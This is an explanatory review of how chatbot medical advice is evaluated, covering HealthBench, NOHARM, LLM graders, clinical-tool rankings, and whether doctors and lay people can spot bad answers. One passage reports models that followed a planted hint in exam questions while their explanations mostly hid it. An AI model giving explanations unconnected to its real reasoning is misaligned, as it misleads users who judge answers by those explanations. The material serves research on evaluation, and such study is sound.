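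Part of the gap between the audit and HealthBench comes from how they score answers. In the insulin example, the answer with an invented fact scored 0.64 on HealthBench, above o3's average. The audit's raters would have called the same answer problematic if following the invented fact could harm the woman, however good the rest of it was. The audit's standard is more relevant to someone who can't tell which sentence is false.

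The audit had no human comparison, so it doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim that its models beat physicians. Doctors might also have struggled with some of the nutrition questions. HealthBench doesn't contradict the audit either, because the audit tested older chatbots than the models in OpenAI's headline result. The models' age probably explains part of the difference, but the published results can't separate its effect from that of the questions. Researchers could separate the two cheaply by putting the audit's 50 questions to a current model and having doctors score the answers by both methods.

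### How far doctors agree

All of these scores depend on experts' judgement, and doctors often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 such judgements from HealthBench by 186 physicians, usually two for each combination of answer and criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

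This agreement is weaker than it sounds, because the physicians said that the answer met the criterion 77% of the time and so would often have agreed by chance. Kappa is only about 0.36, a rough figure because a few cases had more than two raters. Hisada and colleagues found similar raw agreement among Japanese physicians, 75.6%, with a kappa of 0.51.

Differences in strictness between individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in judgements, so removing the harshest raters would barely reduce the disagreement. Missing information made more difference, with physicians disagreeing in 28.0% of cases where the user's message was ambiguous or left something out, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Medical uncertainty hardly raised the rate (13.4%).

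Missing information explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest remains unexplained. But missing information still matters for tests with the public. Participants in the Oxford trial often left out important facts, and doctors will probably disagree more about answers to messages like theirs than about answers to complete vignettes. Disagreement was also above average on emergency referrals, at 25.8%, where a clear standard would be most valuable.

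### Replacing the doctor with an LLM grader

LLM graders using a doctor's rubric agree with doctors about as well as doctors agree with each other. Researchers usually measure this agreement with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to the criteria an answer met and those it missed. On HealthBench, GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 as a grader, while physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the theme. A GPT-5.1 grader averaged 0.759 on *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese test with 82,500 judgements from each of two groups of physicians.

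Hisada and colleagues tried nine grader set-ups, which scored 0.795–0.851 against a final verdict that physicians had reached after reviewing their disagreements. Individual physicians scored 0.756 against each other's first opinions. The final verdict is steadier than a first opinion, so the graders' higher scores don't prove that they had better judgement.

Two graders can agree with doctors about equally often and still give different scores. When Inspect Evals reran HealthBench Consensus on 250 conversations with GPT-4o mini as the grader, OpenAI's o1 had an error rate of 20%, compared with 8% in the original paper. On the hardest HealthBench conversations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.205 in the rerun, compared with 0.02 in the paper. The smaller sample can't explain differences that large. Scores from different graders shouldn't be compared, even if the questions are the same.

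An LLM grader also applies any mistakes in the rubric. Hisada and colleagues found that over a third of the problems they corrected came from HealthBench, not from translation or differences between countries. One rubric deducted 8 points for correct first-aid instructions. Another awarded 7 points for advice to stop a medicine but also deducted 10 for advice to stop that same medicine.

A rubric written for one country can also misgrade answers in another. In a HealthBench conversation about chest pain that came from Brazil, Claude Opus 5.5 told the Japanese-speaking user to call 119, Japan's ambulance number. The answer scored 0.51 under a directly translated rubric, which required Brazilian emergency numbers, and 0.84 under a rubric adapted to Japan. Yet adapting the whole test left the ranking of the 18 models largely unchanged because errors in individual rubrics partly cancelled out,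 so average scores can be good enough to compare models even when the scores of individual answers are badly wrong.

LLM graders do much worse without a doctor's list of what to look for. DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, asked three models to judge whether medical answers left out anything important. The models scored 0.49–0.66, where 0.5 is chance. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, doctors would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers. The strongest of the three models was GPT-5 Mini, so current models may do better.

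Even when a model and a clinician both rated an answer incomplete, their descriptions of what was missing fully matched only 24.6% of the time. In one case, a pregnant woman asked about lifting weights. The clinician objected that the answer didn't warn her about dropping a weight on her abdomen. The model's critique was that the answer said too little about when to stop exercising and about conditions such as preeclampsia. A developer who revised the answer to address the model's critique would have made it longer and still left out the clinician's warning.

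## NOHARM: measuring severe errors in medical advice

HealthBench adds up an answer's good and bad points, so an answer with a dangerous mistake can still score well. NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine) instead counts how often an AI system's medical advice could seriously hurt a patient who followed it. Researchers from Stanford, Harvard's hospitals and the University of California, San Francisco led the project. The latest version, from 2026, covers 20 general LLMs and four clinical retrieval tools, which look up medical articles or guidelines and base their answers on them.

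The advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

### From specialist consultations to a list of actions

The cases began as written questions that primary care doctors at Stanford Health Care sent to specialists in 2023 and 2024. In these consultations, the specialist reads the patient's chart and replies without seeing the patient. The NOHARM team started with 4,356 consultations and chose ten specialties that doctors often consulted. Three doctors then sampled the consultations at random and picked 149 with enough detail and clinical importance.

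They rewrote each case, changing details such as exact ages and lab values so that nobody could trace the patient. Specialists reviewed the rewritten cases, and a case was included only if all its reviewers approved both the case and the recommended care. For 61% of cases, they made small changes to the recommendations or added missing details. The final set has 100 cases, ten per specialty.

To list everything an adviser might plausibly recommend, the team had eight language models propose good and bad actions for each case. The models proposed 17,278 actions in all. A doctor then merged the duplicates with help from two models, which left 4,249 actions, or about 42 per case.

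Three board-certified doctors, at least two of them specialists, independently rated every action on a nine-point scale. The rating shows both whether a doctor should recommend the action and how much harm a mistake could do:

| Rating | Should the adviser recommend it? | What counts as an error | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 8 or 7 | Yes | Leaving it out | Severe (9), moderate (8) or mild (7) |
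| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | Nothing | None |
| 3, 2 or 1 | No | Recommending it | Mild (3), moderate (2) or severe (1) |

An error counts as severe only if all three doctors rated it severe. If one disagreed, it is classed as moderate. If each doctor independently recognised a truly severe error 80% of the time, all three would do so only 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

The rule matters because the team's main measure of agreement is loose. The team reports that the doctors agreed on 95.5% of the actions they considered appropriate or inappropriate, but it counts ratings of 7, 8 and 9 as agreeing with each other. Three doctors could be counted as agreeing even if one thought that leaving out a test would do mild harm, another moderate harm and the third severe harm.

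### Scoring an answer about a urinary infection

The team's simplified example is an uncomplicated urinary tract infection. A good answer might order a urine test, prescribe a standard antibiotic and explain which symptoms should bring the patient back. A bad one might prescribe opioids for the pain or send the patient to the emergency department. The ratings below are invented, but the rules and weights are NOHARM's:

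| Action | Doctors' ratings | Error | Harm | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order a urine test | 8, 8, 8 | Omission | Moderate | 8 |
| Prescribe a standard antibiotic | 9, 9, 9 | Omission | Severe | 24 |
| Explain when to come back | 9, 9, 8 | Omission | Moderate | 8 |
| Prescribe opioids | 1, 1, 1 | Commission | Severe | 24 |

If a chatbot recommends the urine test, the antibiotic and the opioids but doesn't explain when to come back, it makes a severe error of commission and a moderate error of omission. Two of the three doctors rated the omission as severe, which isn't enough for it to count as severe. A case with even one severe error counts toward the severe-harm rate, however good the rest of the answer is.

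NOHARM also gives each answer an overall score, the harmonic mean of two percentages, which stays low if either one is low. Here, appropriate recommendations made up 57% of the weight of everything the chatbot recommended (32 out of 56) and 80% of the weight of everything it should have recommended (32 out of 40), so the score is 0.67.

Another chatbot recommends the urine test, explains when to come back and doesn't prescribe opioids, but it leaves out the antibiotic. All of its recommendations are appropriate, but they cover only 40% of the weight they should, so it scores 0.57. An answer with only appropriate recommendations can therefore score lower than one that prescribes opioids for a bladder infection.

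### What the harm rates mean

The clinical tools had the lowest rates of severe harm. Among the general models, rates ranged from 8.9% for GPT-5.5 to nearly 25% for Llama 4 Maverick (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026, *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*).

The team also scored an imaginary adviser that recommends nothing. Its severe-harm rate was 37%, higher than that of any of the AI systems. Since this adviser omits everything, 37% should also be the share of cases with at least one action that all three doctors thought critical. A severe omission was possible only in those cases. GPT-5.5 therefore made severe omissions in at most about a quarter of them (8.9 out of 37), and Llama 4 Maverick in at most two-thirds.

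NOHARM tested cases difficult enough for a doctor to consult a specialist, and its team warns against reading its rates as the frequency of harm in real care. Klaus and MacCarthy go beyond its findings when they write that GPT-5.5's health answers could cause severe harm almost one time in ten. Someone who asks how long a cold lasts probably runs a much smaller risk than that.

The rates are also imprecise. With only 100 separate cases, a rate of 9% has a margin of roughly five percentage points either way.

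### Why omissions are hard to notice

One NOHARM case involves a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma. Five days after an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab, she had a severe reaction. She turned blue, and her blood pressure and heart rate became unstable. She wants to continue treatment, and her next dose is due in two weeks. GPT-5.5 advised stopping the next infusion and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead cautiously, with other drugs beforehand and a slower infusion.

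The patient can at least see Gemini's dangerous advice. She might find it odd to be given the same drug again, and she could ask her oncologist or look up the reaction. If an answer gave only sensible advice about managing the rash and left out the need to stop the drug, it would contain nothing for her to question. Checking its facts and sources would confirm that what it said was right. As the team puts it, an incomplete answer from a trusted system "looks identical to one that is comprehensive".

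A user can ask whether the chatbot has left anything out. This may help, but users can't tell when to stop asking unless they know what a complete answer contains. In NOHARM, a lay user would need the doctors' list of 42 actions to know that.

Omissions made up a larger share of severe errors in weaker systems. They can also depend heavily on the subject. *IatroBench* (2026), another medical benchmark, scores the harm from omissions on a scale from 0 to 4. GPT-5.2 scored 0 on several emergency scenarios but 4 on a harm-reduction scenario where Claude Opus, Gemini, DeepSeek and Mistral all scored 1. A user who had got good advice from GPT-5.2 in an emergency would have had no reason to expect such a harmful omission in its advice on harm reduction.

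A second model can catch some of the errors the first one misses. The NOHARM team found that having models revise each other's answers worked better than having a model revise its own, by an average of 2.6 points. That fits Tan and colleagues' finding that models from different developers often make different mistakes. But the gain depended on having a strong model do the final review, and some combinations did no better than a single model. A lay user who gets two different answers still has to decide which model should give the final answer.

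### Irrelevant details and memorised answers

Doctors' notes contain plenty of information that shouldn't affect the advice. To test whether such information did affect it, the team had a model suggest 20 changes to each case, such as an extra item of medical history. Specialists chose ten per case that should leave the recommendations the same. The 1,000 variants and the 100 original cases made 1,100 tasks.

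When the team scored each system only on its worst result for each case, scores fell as it included more variants. Some drop is inevitable, because the worst of 11 results can't be better than their average. But the clinical tools' scores fell less than the general models', so their advice was more consistent.

Even so, most of the variation was between cases, not between versions of the same case. The correlation between versions of the same case was between 0.5 and 0.85, where 0 means their results are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. The errors therefore resemble those of the hypothetical system Fixed more than those of Scattered.

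Models can also do well on a public test by memorising it. The team released 30% of the cases in June 2026 and kept the other 70% private. It then built two systems that had access to the public cases in advance. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the cases and their recommended answers in its prompt, and a small medical model had trained on the cases. Both were almost perfect on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones. None of the 24 systems in the study showed that pattern.

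### Checking the grader

LLMs also mark the answers. One model finds the actions an answer recommends and matches them to the doctors' list, and another corrects the first model's mistakes. The doctors' ratings, rather than the models' judgment, then determine whether there was an error and how severe it was.

The team checked the grader on 1,410 decisions about whether an answer covered a particular action. The grader agreed with three doctors at a kappa of 0.80, and the doctors agreed with one another at 0.78. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader made almost no difference (0.82 and 0.80). HealthBench's physicians reached only about 0.36. The two benchmarks' figures aren't fully comparable, because NOHARM's kappa gives partial credit for near misses. Judging whether an answer ordered a blood count, as in NOHARM, is also easier than judging whether an explanation was adequate,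 as in HealthBench.

LLM graders can be much less dependable on other tasks. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compared eight models with physicians on five kinds of clinical marking, and none matched the physicians' own level of agreement on all five. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) had five small models judge harm without any doctors. The models differed widely in how severely they judged, and one gave scores for social harm, such as stereotyping, about twice the group's average. NOHARM avoids this problem by leaving such judgements to doctors, which took 12,747 expert ratings for 100 cases.

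### How much the omission figure exaggerates

The team acknowledges that its grader is very strict. The grader often records an omission when an answer implies an action without stating it. For example, a doctor could reasonably take "treat as cellulitis" to include prescribing an antibiotic. Many omissions also involved counselling and follow-up, which may not have seemed part of the request, although some of the prompts explicitly asked for complete advice.

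When the team left out whole categories, such as counselling or referrals, the ranking of the systems barely changed, which is good evidence that strict scoring didn't decide which systems did best. It doesn't show whether the true rate for GPT-5.5 is 8.9% or, say, 5%. Doctors could check this by reading the answers with severe omissions and marking those where a competent colleague would have done the right thing anyway.

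The strict standard is closer to the right one for lay users, though. A doctor can fill in a missing step from training, but a patient who isn't told to come back if the fever returns may not know to do so.

A bigger problem is that the cases differ from what patients ask. A doctor wrote each case with the relevant history and test results, and the specialists then filled in missing details. Participants in the Oxford trial left out important facts even when they had a written case in front of them, so a patient with one of these conditions would probably give the model less information. Patients also ask many easier questions. Missing information would raise the error rate and easier questions would lower it, but NOHARM can't show which effect is larger. It also allows only one reply, so asking a good question doesn't improve a model's score.

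Most of the doctors who set the standard were specialists at academic medical centres. They may expect more tests and referrals than a good family doctor would order. If so, some of the omissions counted as errors reflect the specialists' style of practice. The unanimity rule protects against one doctor's eccentric opinion but not against a habit all three share.

On the other hand, the list of actions may have a gap that lets some systems score too well. The list came from eight language models, so an important action that all eight overlooked might be missing, and a system that also overlooked it would lose no marks.

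### The dispute over specialised tools

NOHARM found that clinical tools were safer than general models, but in a well-known study from NYU Langone Health, a hospital group in New York, the general models scored higher. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 against OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two tools that doctors use to look up evidence. On 500 HealthBench prompts, the general models scored 87.7–97.0% and the clinical tools 74.3–75.2%. The gap was smaller on 500 licensing exam questions, where the general models scored 91.4–96.2% and the clinical tools 88.4–89.6%.

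*Nature Medicine* published a revised version in June 2026. According to the *Peer Review File*, a reviewer had objected that OpenAI wrote HealthBench, that an OpenAI model graded the answers, and that an OpenAI model won. The researchers switched to newer models and had a panel of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic grade the answers. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that GPT then scored 88.0% on HealthBench and OpenEvidence scored 62.6%. The gap grew from about 23 points to about 25, so bias from a single OpenAI grader probably didn't cause it.

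The researchers also added 100 questions that clinicians had sent to NYU Langone's own GPT chatbot. Twelve clinicians scored the answers from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written them. The general models averaged 3.52–3.62 and the clinical tools 3.17–3.24. The clinicians often disagreed about individual answers, but all 12 ranked the general models higher overall.

Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and accused the researchers of hiding a conflict of interest. The company said the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product, and that it had refused. The senior author, Eric Oermann, said they had followed the disclosure rules and stood by their results.

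A third study favoured OpenEvidence. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared pairs of anonymous answers to 620 questions in their own specialties. On accuracy, they preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons and GPT-5.5 in 14.7%, with the rest tied. OpenEvidence ran the surveys and paid the physicians, about half of whom had accounts with it. Physicians without accounts favoured OpenEvidence by a smaller margin, but still rated it above the general models.

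In both studies, the questions came from the winning side. NYU Langone took its questions from a GPT chatbot, and Feng and colleagues took theirs from OpenEvidence. This could have favored the winners, because doctors probably learn what each tool does well and take their other questions elsewhere. But it can't fully explain the results, because OpenEvidence also won when Feng and colleagues' specialist physicians compared answers to 187 HealthBench questions side by side. OpenEvidence did badly on the same benchmark when models marked each answer against a rubric. The difference may be due to the method of marking or to newer versions of the systems.

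Neither company supplied NOHARM's questions. Several researchers on its team have worked as consultants or visiting researchers for Google or Google DeepMind, but those ties would not favour a win for the clinical tools. Four other differences could explain why its results conflict with those of Vishwanath and colleagues.

- **What earns marks.** HealthBench gives credit for clear communication and for suiting the answer to the reader. On the clinicians' questions, OpenEvidence was comparable on correctness and weakest on clarity. NOHARM gives no marks for clarity and heavy penalties for missing a critical action. The clinicians at NYU Langone found no significant difference in harmful content, although 100 questions are too few to compare rare errors.
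- **Which tools took part.** NOHARM tested four tools whose makers gave it automated access, and a company that expects to do well may be more willing to agree. Vishwanath and colleagues typed their questions into the public websites. UpToDate refused 19% of the clinicians' questions, which probably cost it marks.
- **Who the answer is for.** Many HealthBench conversations involve patients, whereas OpenEvidence and UpToDate write for clinicians. NOHARM's consultations between doctors are much closer to what these tools are for.
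- **The prompt.** In NOHARM, general models did best with instructions to be complete, while many of the clinical tools did better without them. The choice of prompt can therefore widen or narrow the gap.

The rankings of individual models conflict too. GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate of severe harm among NOHARM's general models, but the physicians in Feng and colleagues' study rated it last on all five qualities they judged, including accuracy. Its answers were usually shorter than the ones they were compared with, and physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate, though a short answer can contain every critical action and still seem less complete than a long one.

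The word "specialised" adds to the confusion because it can describe either a model trained further on medical text or a tool that searches current guidelines. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) found that general models gave more answers free of hallucinations than medical models did (76.6% against 51.3%). But the medical models included MedGemma, which is of the first kind, so its weakness is not evidence against retrieval.

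Companies have been quick to use the rankings. In July, Mullie (2026) announced in *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study* that his company's tool had beaten its rivals on NOHARM. However, the NOHARM team found no statistically significant differences among the clinical tools.

Adam Rodman, a senior author of NOHARM, told Spichak that he looks up simple things like drug doses in OpenEvidence, but takes a difficult case to a general model when he needs a second opinion.

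## Whether doctors and lay people can tell good answers from bad

A doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion can overrule bad advice only if they notice that it is wrong. Experiments suggest that doctors notice only some of the time. They accept bad advice that they had the knowledge to reject, and they disregard good advice that would have helped the patient. Lay people have less medical knowledge to judge answers by, and the other cues they might use are less reliable for chatbots than for human experts.

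### Doctors who see an answer and its sources

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. They built a retrieval system called CORA, which searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, then has a language model (Meta's Llama 4 Scout in this experiment) choose an answer using the passages it found.

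Each physician worked through 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited and marked whether each passage supported that answer. Finally, they kept or changed their own answer. The researchers asked them to judge the passages separately from whether they thought CORA was right, and didn't tell them in the invitation that some of its answers were wrong.

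The 46 physicians' average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

These totals include many decisions in which CORA and the physician were both right, so it made no difference whom the physician trusted. To measure reliance, Chanda and colleagues looked only at decisions in which exactly one of them was right. They calculated two rates:

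- Relative AI reliance is how often physicians switched to CORA's answer when they were wrong and CORA was right. They did so in 110 of 171 decisions, or 64.3%.
- Relative self-reliance is how often physicians kept their own answer when they were right and CORA was wrong. They did so in 31 of 48 decisions, or 64.6%.

Someone who always copied CORA would score 100% on the first rate and 0% on the second, and someone who always ignored it would score the reverse. The physicians were clearly using some judgement, but they made the wrong choice more than a third of the time in each situation. (CORA's wrong advice accounts for 17 of the 23 abandoned right answers. By subtraction, the other six came from questions that CORA also got right, so those physicians may simply have second-guessed themselves.)

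The physicians would have done better on average by copying CORA every time. Judging from the counts, CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, about five percentage points more than the physicians with its help.

### A citation that seems to support a wrong answer

Both rates depended heavily on whether the physician thought that at least one cited passage supported CORA's answer:

| | Citation seemed to support it | No citation seemed to support it |
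|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians who had the right answer almost always kept it when a wrong answer seemed to have no support, but they gave it up about two-thirds of the time when the wrong answer seemed to have support.

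The numbers in the bottom row are small, and the margins of error run from 17% to 53% for supported answers and from 79% to 100% for unsupported ones. The difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Trusting CORA's answer was reasonable when a citation seemed to support it. In the 144 decisions where exactly one side was right and a citation seemed supportive, CORA was right in 121. Chanda and colleagues also looked at 192 questions that were each rated by three physicians. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where a majority saw support and 65.8% of the others. But these percentages imply that 11 of its 24 wrong answers had apparent support, so a physician who judged answers only by their citations would have missed nearly half the errors.

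A passage can seem to support a wrong answer because it covers the right disease and drug but doesn't settle the question. For example, a guideline that recommends isotretinoin for severe acne closely matches a question about a patient with severe acne. But if the patient is pregnant, following it would be dangerous, because isotretinoin causes birth defects.

The study can't show that the citations caused the physicians to change their minds. A physician who already found CORA's answer persuasive may have been quicker to see support for it in the passages, despite being told to judge the two separately. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would settle this. Researchers would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support the answer, contradict it or only match its topic, or with no passages.

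The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, so it doesn't show that physicians would be better off without the citations. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that showing sources made users less likely to rely on wrong answers. The two results are compatible. Sources help when readers can see that they don't support the answer, as physicians did in 23 of those 25 decisions, but may do harm when they only appear to support it.

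Newer models would make fewer errors. On a larger set of similar questions, CORA was right 93.0% of the time when it used GPT-5. That figure doesn't measure how many of the remaining errors doctors would catch, which matters more as errors become rarer and doctors come to expect right answers.

### Doctors who leave out good advice

Multiple-choice questions can't show what a doctor would have forgotten to do. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduced the NOHARM benchmark. In 2026 the team added a randomised trial in which 101 US generalist doctors wrote full management plans for the benchmark's cases. Each doctor did six cases: two with web searches and reference works but no AI, two with a chat window for GPT-5.4, and two with any tools they liked. The grader that assessed the AI systems' advice also assessed the doctors' plans.

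Doctors scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI, but still lower than many AI systems did alone. In the chat transcripts, GPT-5.4 often recommended something appropriate that the doctor then left out of the plan, which partly explains the gap. Conversations averaged only 1.8 messages per case, although doctors who sent more messages did no better. Some doctors who could have used AI didn't use it.

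Wu and colleagues calculated how the doctors' plans would have scored if the doctors had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations, including the bad ones. The combined plans would have scored higher than either the doctors' own plans or GPT-5.4's advice alone. So the doctors' plans included things that GPT-5.4's advice lacked, and the two together contained most of what was needed.

Some of the gap between doctors and AI probably comes from the scoring. NOHARM's strict grader puts doctors at a disadvantage, because they are used to writing for colleagues who can fill in implied steps. Doctors also got no credit for sensible ideas that weren't on the benchmark's list of actions. These problems matter less when comparing doctors with and without AI, since they affect both groups.

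The dermatologists had also turned down good advice, in 61 of the 171 decisions where CORA could have corrected them. Telling doctors to be more sceptical of AI would therefore be a poor remedy. It might save some of the 17 right answers that physicians dropped because of CORA's advice, but it would probably also lose some of the 110 corrections.

### How lay people rate the same answers

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, asked five physicians and ten lay people to rate answers from ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 health questions from Reddit. Each model answered every question, and the raters didn't know which model had written which answer. The physicians rated the models clearly differently, scoring ChatGPT best on accuracy, completeness and urgency and lowest on potential harm. The lay people rated all three about equally well.

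Lay raters also tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when the physicians rated them more accurate and complete. But lay trust in Gemini's answers rose with the physicians' accuracy ratings.

This is weak evidence because there were only ten lay raters, most of them young. The two groups also judged different qualities. Physicians rated accuracy and harm, while lay people rated trustworthiness, clarity and how easy the advice was to act on. An answer can be clear without being complete. The physicians found almost no invented facts in any of the answers, so the lay raters mostly failed to tell good answers from better ones.

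A larger study used worse answers. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took questions from a site where doctors reply to the public and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians sorted GPT-3's answers into high and low accuracy. In one experiment, 96 lay people read a mixture without knowing who had written each answer:

| | Doctors' answers | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
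|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness, out of 5 | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice, out of 5 | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Readers trusted the low-accuracy answers about as much as the doctors' answers. In another experiment, they guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and were right about half the time, as expected by chance.

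An answer could be labeled "low accuracy", though, even if three physicians said it was "maybe" accurate and the fourth said it was accurate. The physicians who set the labels also knew that an AI had written the answers, which appears to have affected their ratings. Three of them rated the AI's answers well below the doctors' on accuracy and completeness, while six other physicians who didn't know the source found no significant difference. So some of the "low accuracy" answers that lay people trusted may have been acceptable.

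Lay people catch some errors, especially obvious ones. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 short chatbot replies about problems such as chest pain and fever in a child. Depending on the reply, 62–87% of participants called accurate advice accurate. The share who called inaccurate advice accurate ranged from 11%, for the statement that heartburn is never dangerous, to 36%, for a reply that attributed a headache with disturbed vision to eye strain or dehydration and recommended rest and water.

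The second reply is more dangerous because it offers an ordinary explanation for symptoms that can be serious. Other cues didn't help much. Participants thought the chatbot sounded confident even when its wording was tentative, and disclaimers had no consistent effect on whether they would seek a second opinion. The study found no sign that people who felt confident about understanding health information were better or worse at withholding trust. The exact percentages deserve some caution because the researchers judged the replies' accuracy without a clinician and showed everyone the replies in the same order.

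Patients can also be wary of chatbots when the stakes are higher. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a patient panel trusted replies from a chatbot and from physicians equally on messages about general cancer education. For replies about medical decisions, 49% of the panel's ratings put the chatbot in the two lowest categories of trust, compared with 7% for the physicians. Patients' ratings alone can't show whether that distrust was deserved.

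People with expertise can also disagree about specific errors. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, three evaluators, classed as beginner, advanced and expert, read 70 pairs of answers to questions about medication. They almost always agreed that the physician's answer was better than ChatGPT's. But the beginner found false information in 46% of ChatGPT's answers, the advanced evaluator in 33% and the expert in 56%. A reader may be able to tell which of two answers is better and still miss a harmful error.

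### What a person without expertise can go on

Philosophers have long asked how someone can choose between experts without being one. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) considers a novice who hears two experts disagree and can't become an expert before having to decide. He lists five kinds of evidence that might help: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, signs of bias, and track records. A person whose chatbot disagrees with their doctor, or with another chatbot, faces much the same problem.

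A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true or whether they support the conclusion. Goldman thinks the novice can still learn something from a debate between two experts. If one answers every objection and the other can't, the first probably knows more. He considers quick, smooth replies a much weaker sign, because a well-coached witness can produce them.

Chatbots write fluently on nearly any subject, so fluency is an even weaker sign of expertise in them than in people. The reasons they give may also have little to do with how they reached their answers. Afolabi and colleagues added a line to exam questions that named a wrong option as correct, and the three models they tested chose that option 74–85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time. An argument can be sound even if it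 played no part in producing the answer. But a novice who can't check the argument is treating it as a sign of expertise, and it is a poor sign if the model can write one for any answer it is given.

**Agreement.** Asking more experts seems an obvious way to settle a dispute, but Goldman shows that it depends on how independent they are. Suppose X and Y both say that a claim H is true. Their agreement changes the odds of H by this ratio:

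P(X says H | H true) / P(X says H | H false) × P(Y says H | X says H, H true) / P(Y says H | X says H, H false)

The first fraction measures the evidence from X alone. If Y is just as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, the second fraction equals 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes.

Agreement between two chatbots is weaker evidence when they tend to be wrong on the same questions. If each is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, they will both be right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so an answer they agree on is right 98.8% of the time (81 out of 82). If instead each has a 60% chance of being wrong whenever the other is, they will both be right 86% of the time and both wrong 6%, so an agreed answer is right only 93.5% of the time, which loses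 most of the improvement over a single chatbot's 90%.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Tan and colleagues' much lower figure of 9.6% isn't comparable because it covers only errors that a model repeats every time. Agreement between chatbots is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, but a second chatbot is still worth asking, mainly because disagreement is a warning.

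(Goldman's argument has its critics. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but argues that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions isn't true in general.)

A novice can tell from a degree or licence that experts have tested its holder. Leading models pass medical licensing exams, but a licence is reassuring partly because people who pass have usually also learned to examine patients and ask about missing symptoms. In the Oxford trial, a model's exam score on a condition barely predicted how well people did with its help.

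**Interests.** Goldman thinks bias is one of the easier things for a novice to find out about. He cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

This kind of evidence helps a reader discount an advertisement, but not work out whether the answer on their screen is wrong. In the publicity about NOHARM, for example, Doximity and AMBOSS both claimed a win, with AMBOSS advertising that its tool had the lowest rate of severe errors. OpenEvidence advised taking the benchmark "with a grain of salt" but promoted another result from the same paper, that doctors free to use any tool had chosen OpenEvidence more often than all other outside chatbots combined. A reader with no medical knowledge can see that each company chose the result that suited it.

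Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence lay people have for judging experts. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone can see on the day whether the prediction was right. Similarly, a car owner who can't diagnose a fault can tell whether the mechanic's repair worked.

Medical outcomes are a less dependable check, and a person's own experience is too limited to reveal rare errors. Someone who has had 20 good answers in a row can't rule out an error rate as high as 14%, since a system with that rate would produce such a run about one time in 20. Companies also replace their models every few months, often under the same product name. Goldman suggests that proven experts can vouch for the people they train, but a new model doesn't reliably have the strengths of the one it replaces.

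A useful track record for a chatbot therefore has to come from someone who tests many answers and repeats the test when the model changes. The novice then has to decide whether to trust the tester. This is easier than deciding whether to trust the chatbot, because a tester can publish the questions and has less to gain from the result than the company selling the chatbot.

### Checks that experts can apply

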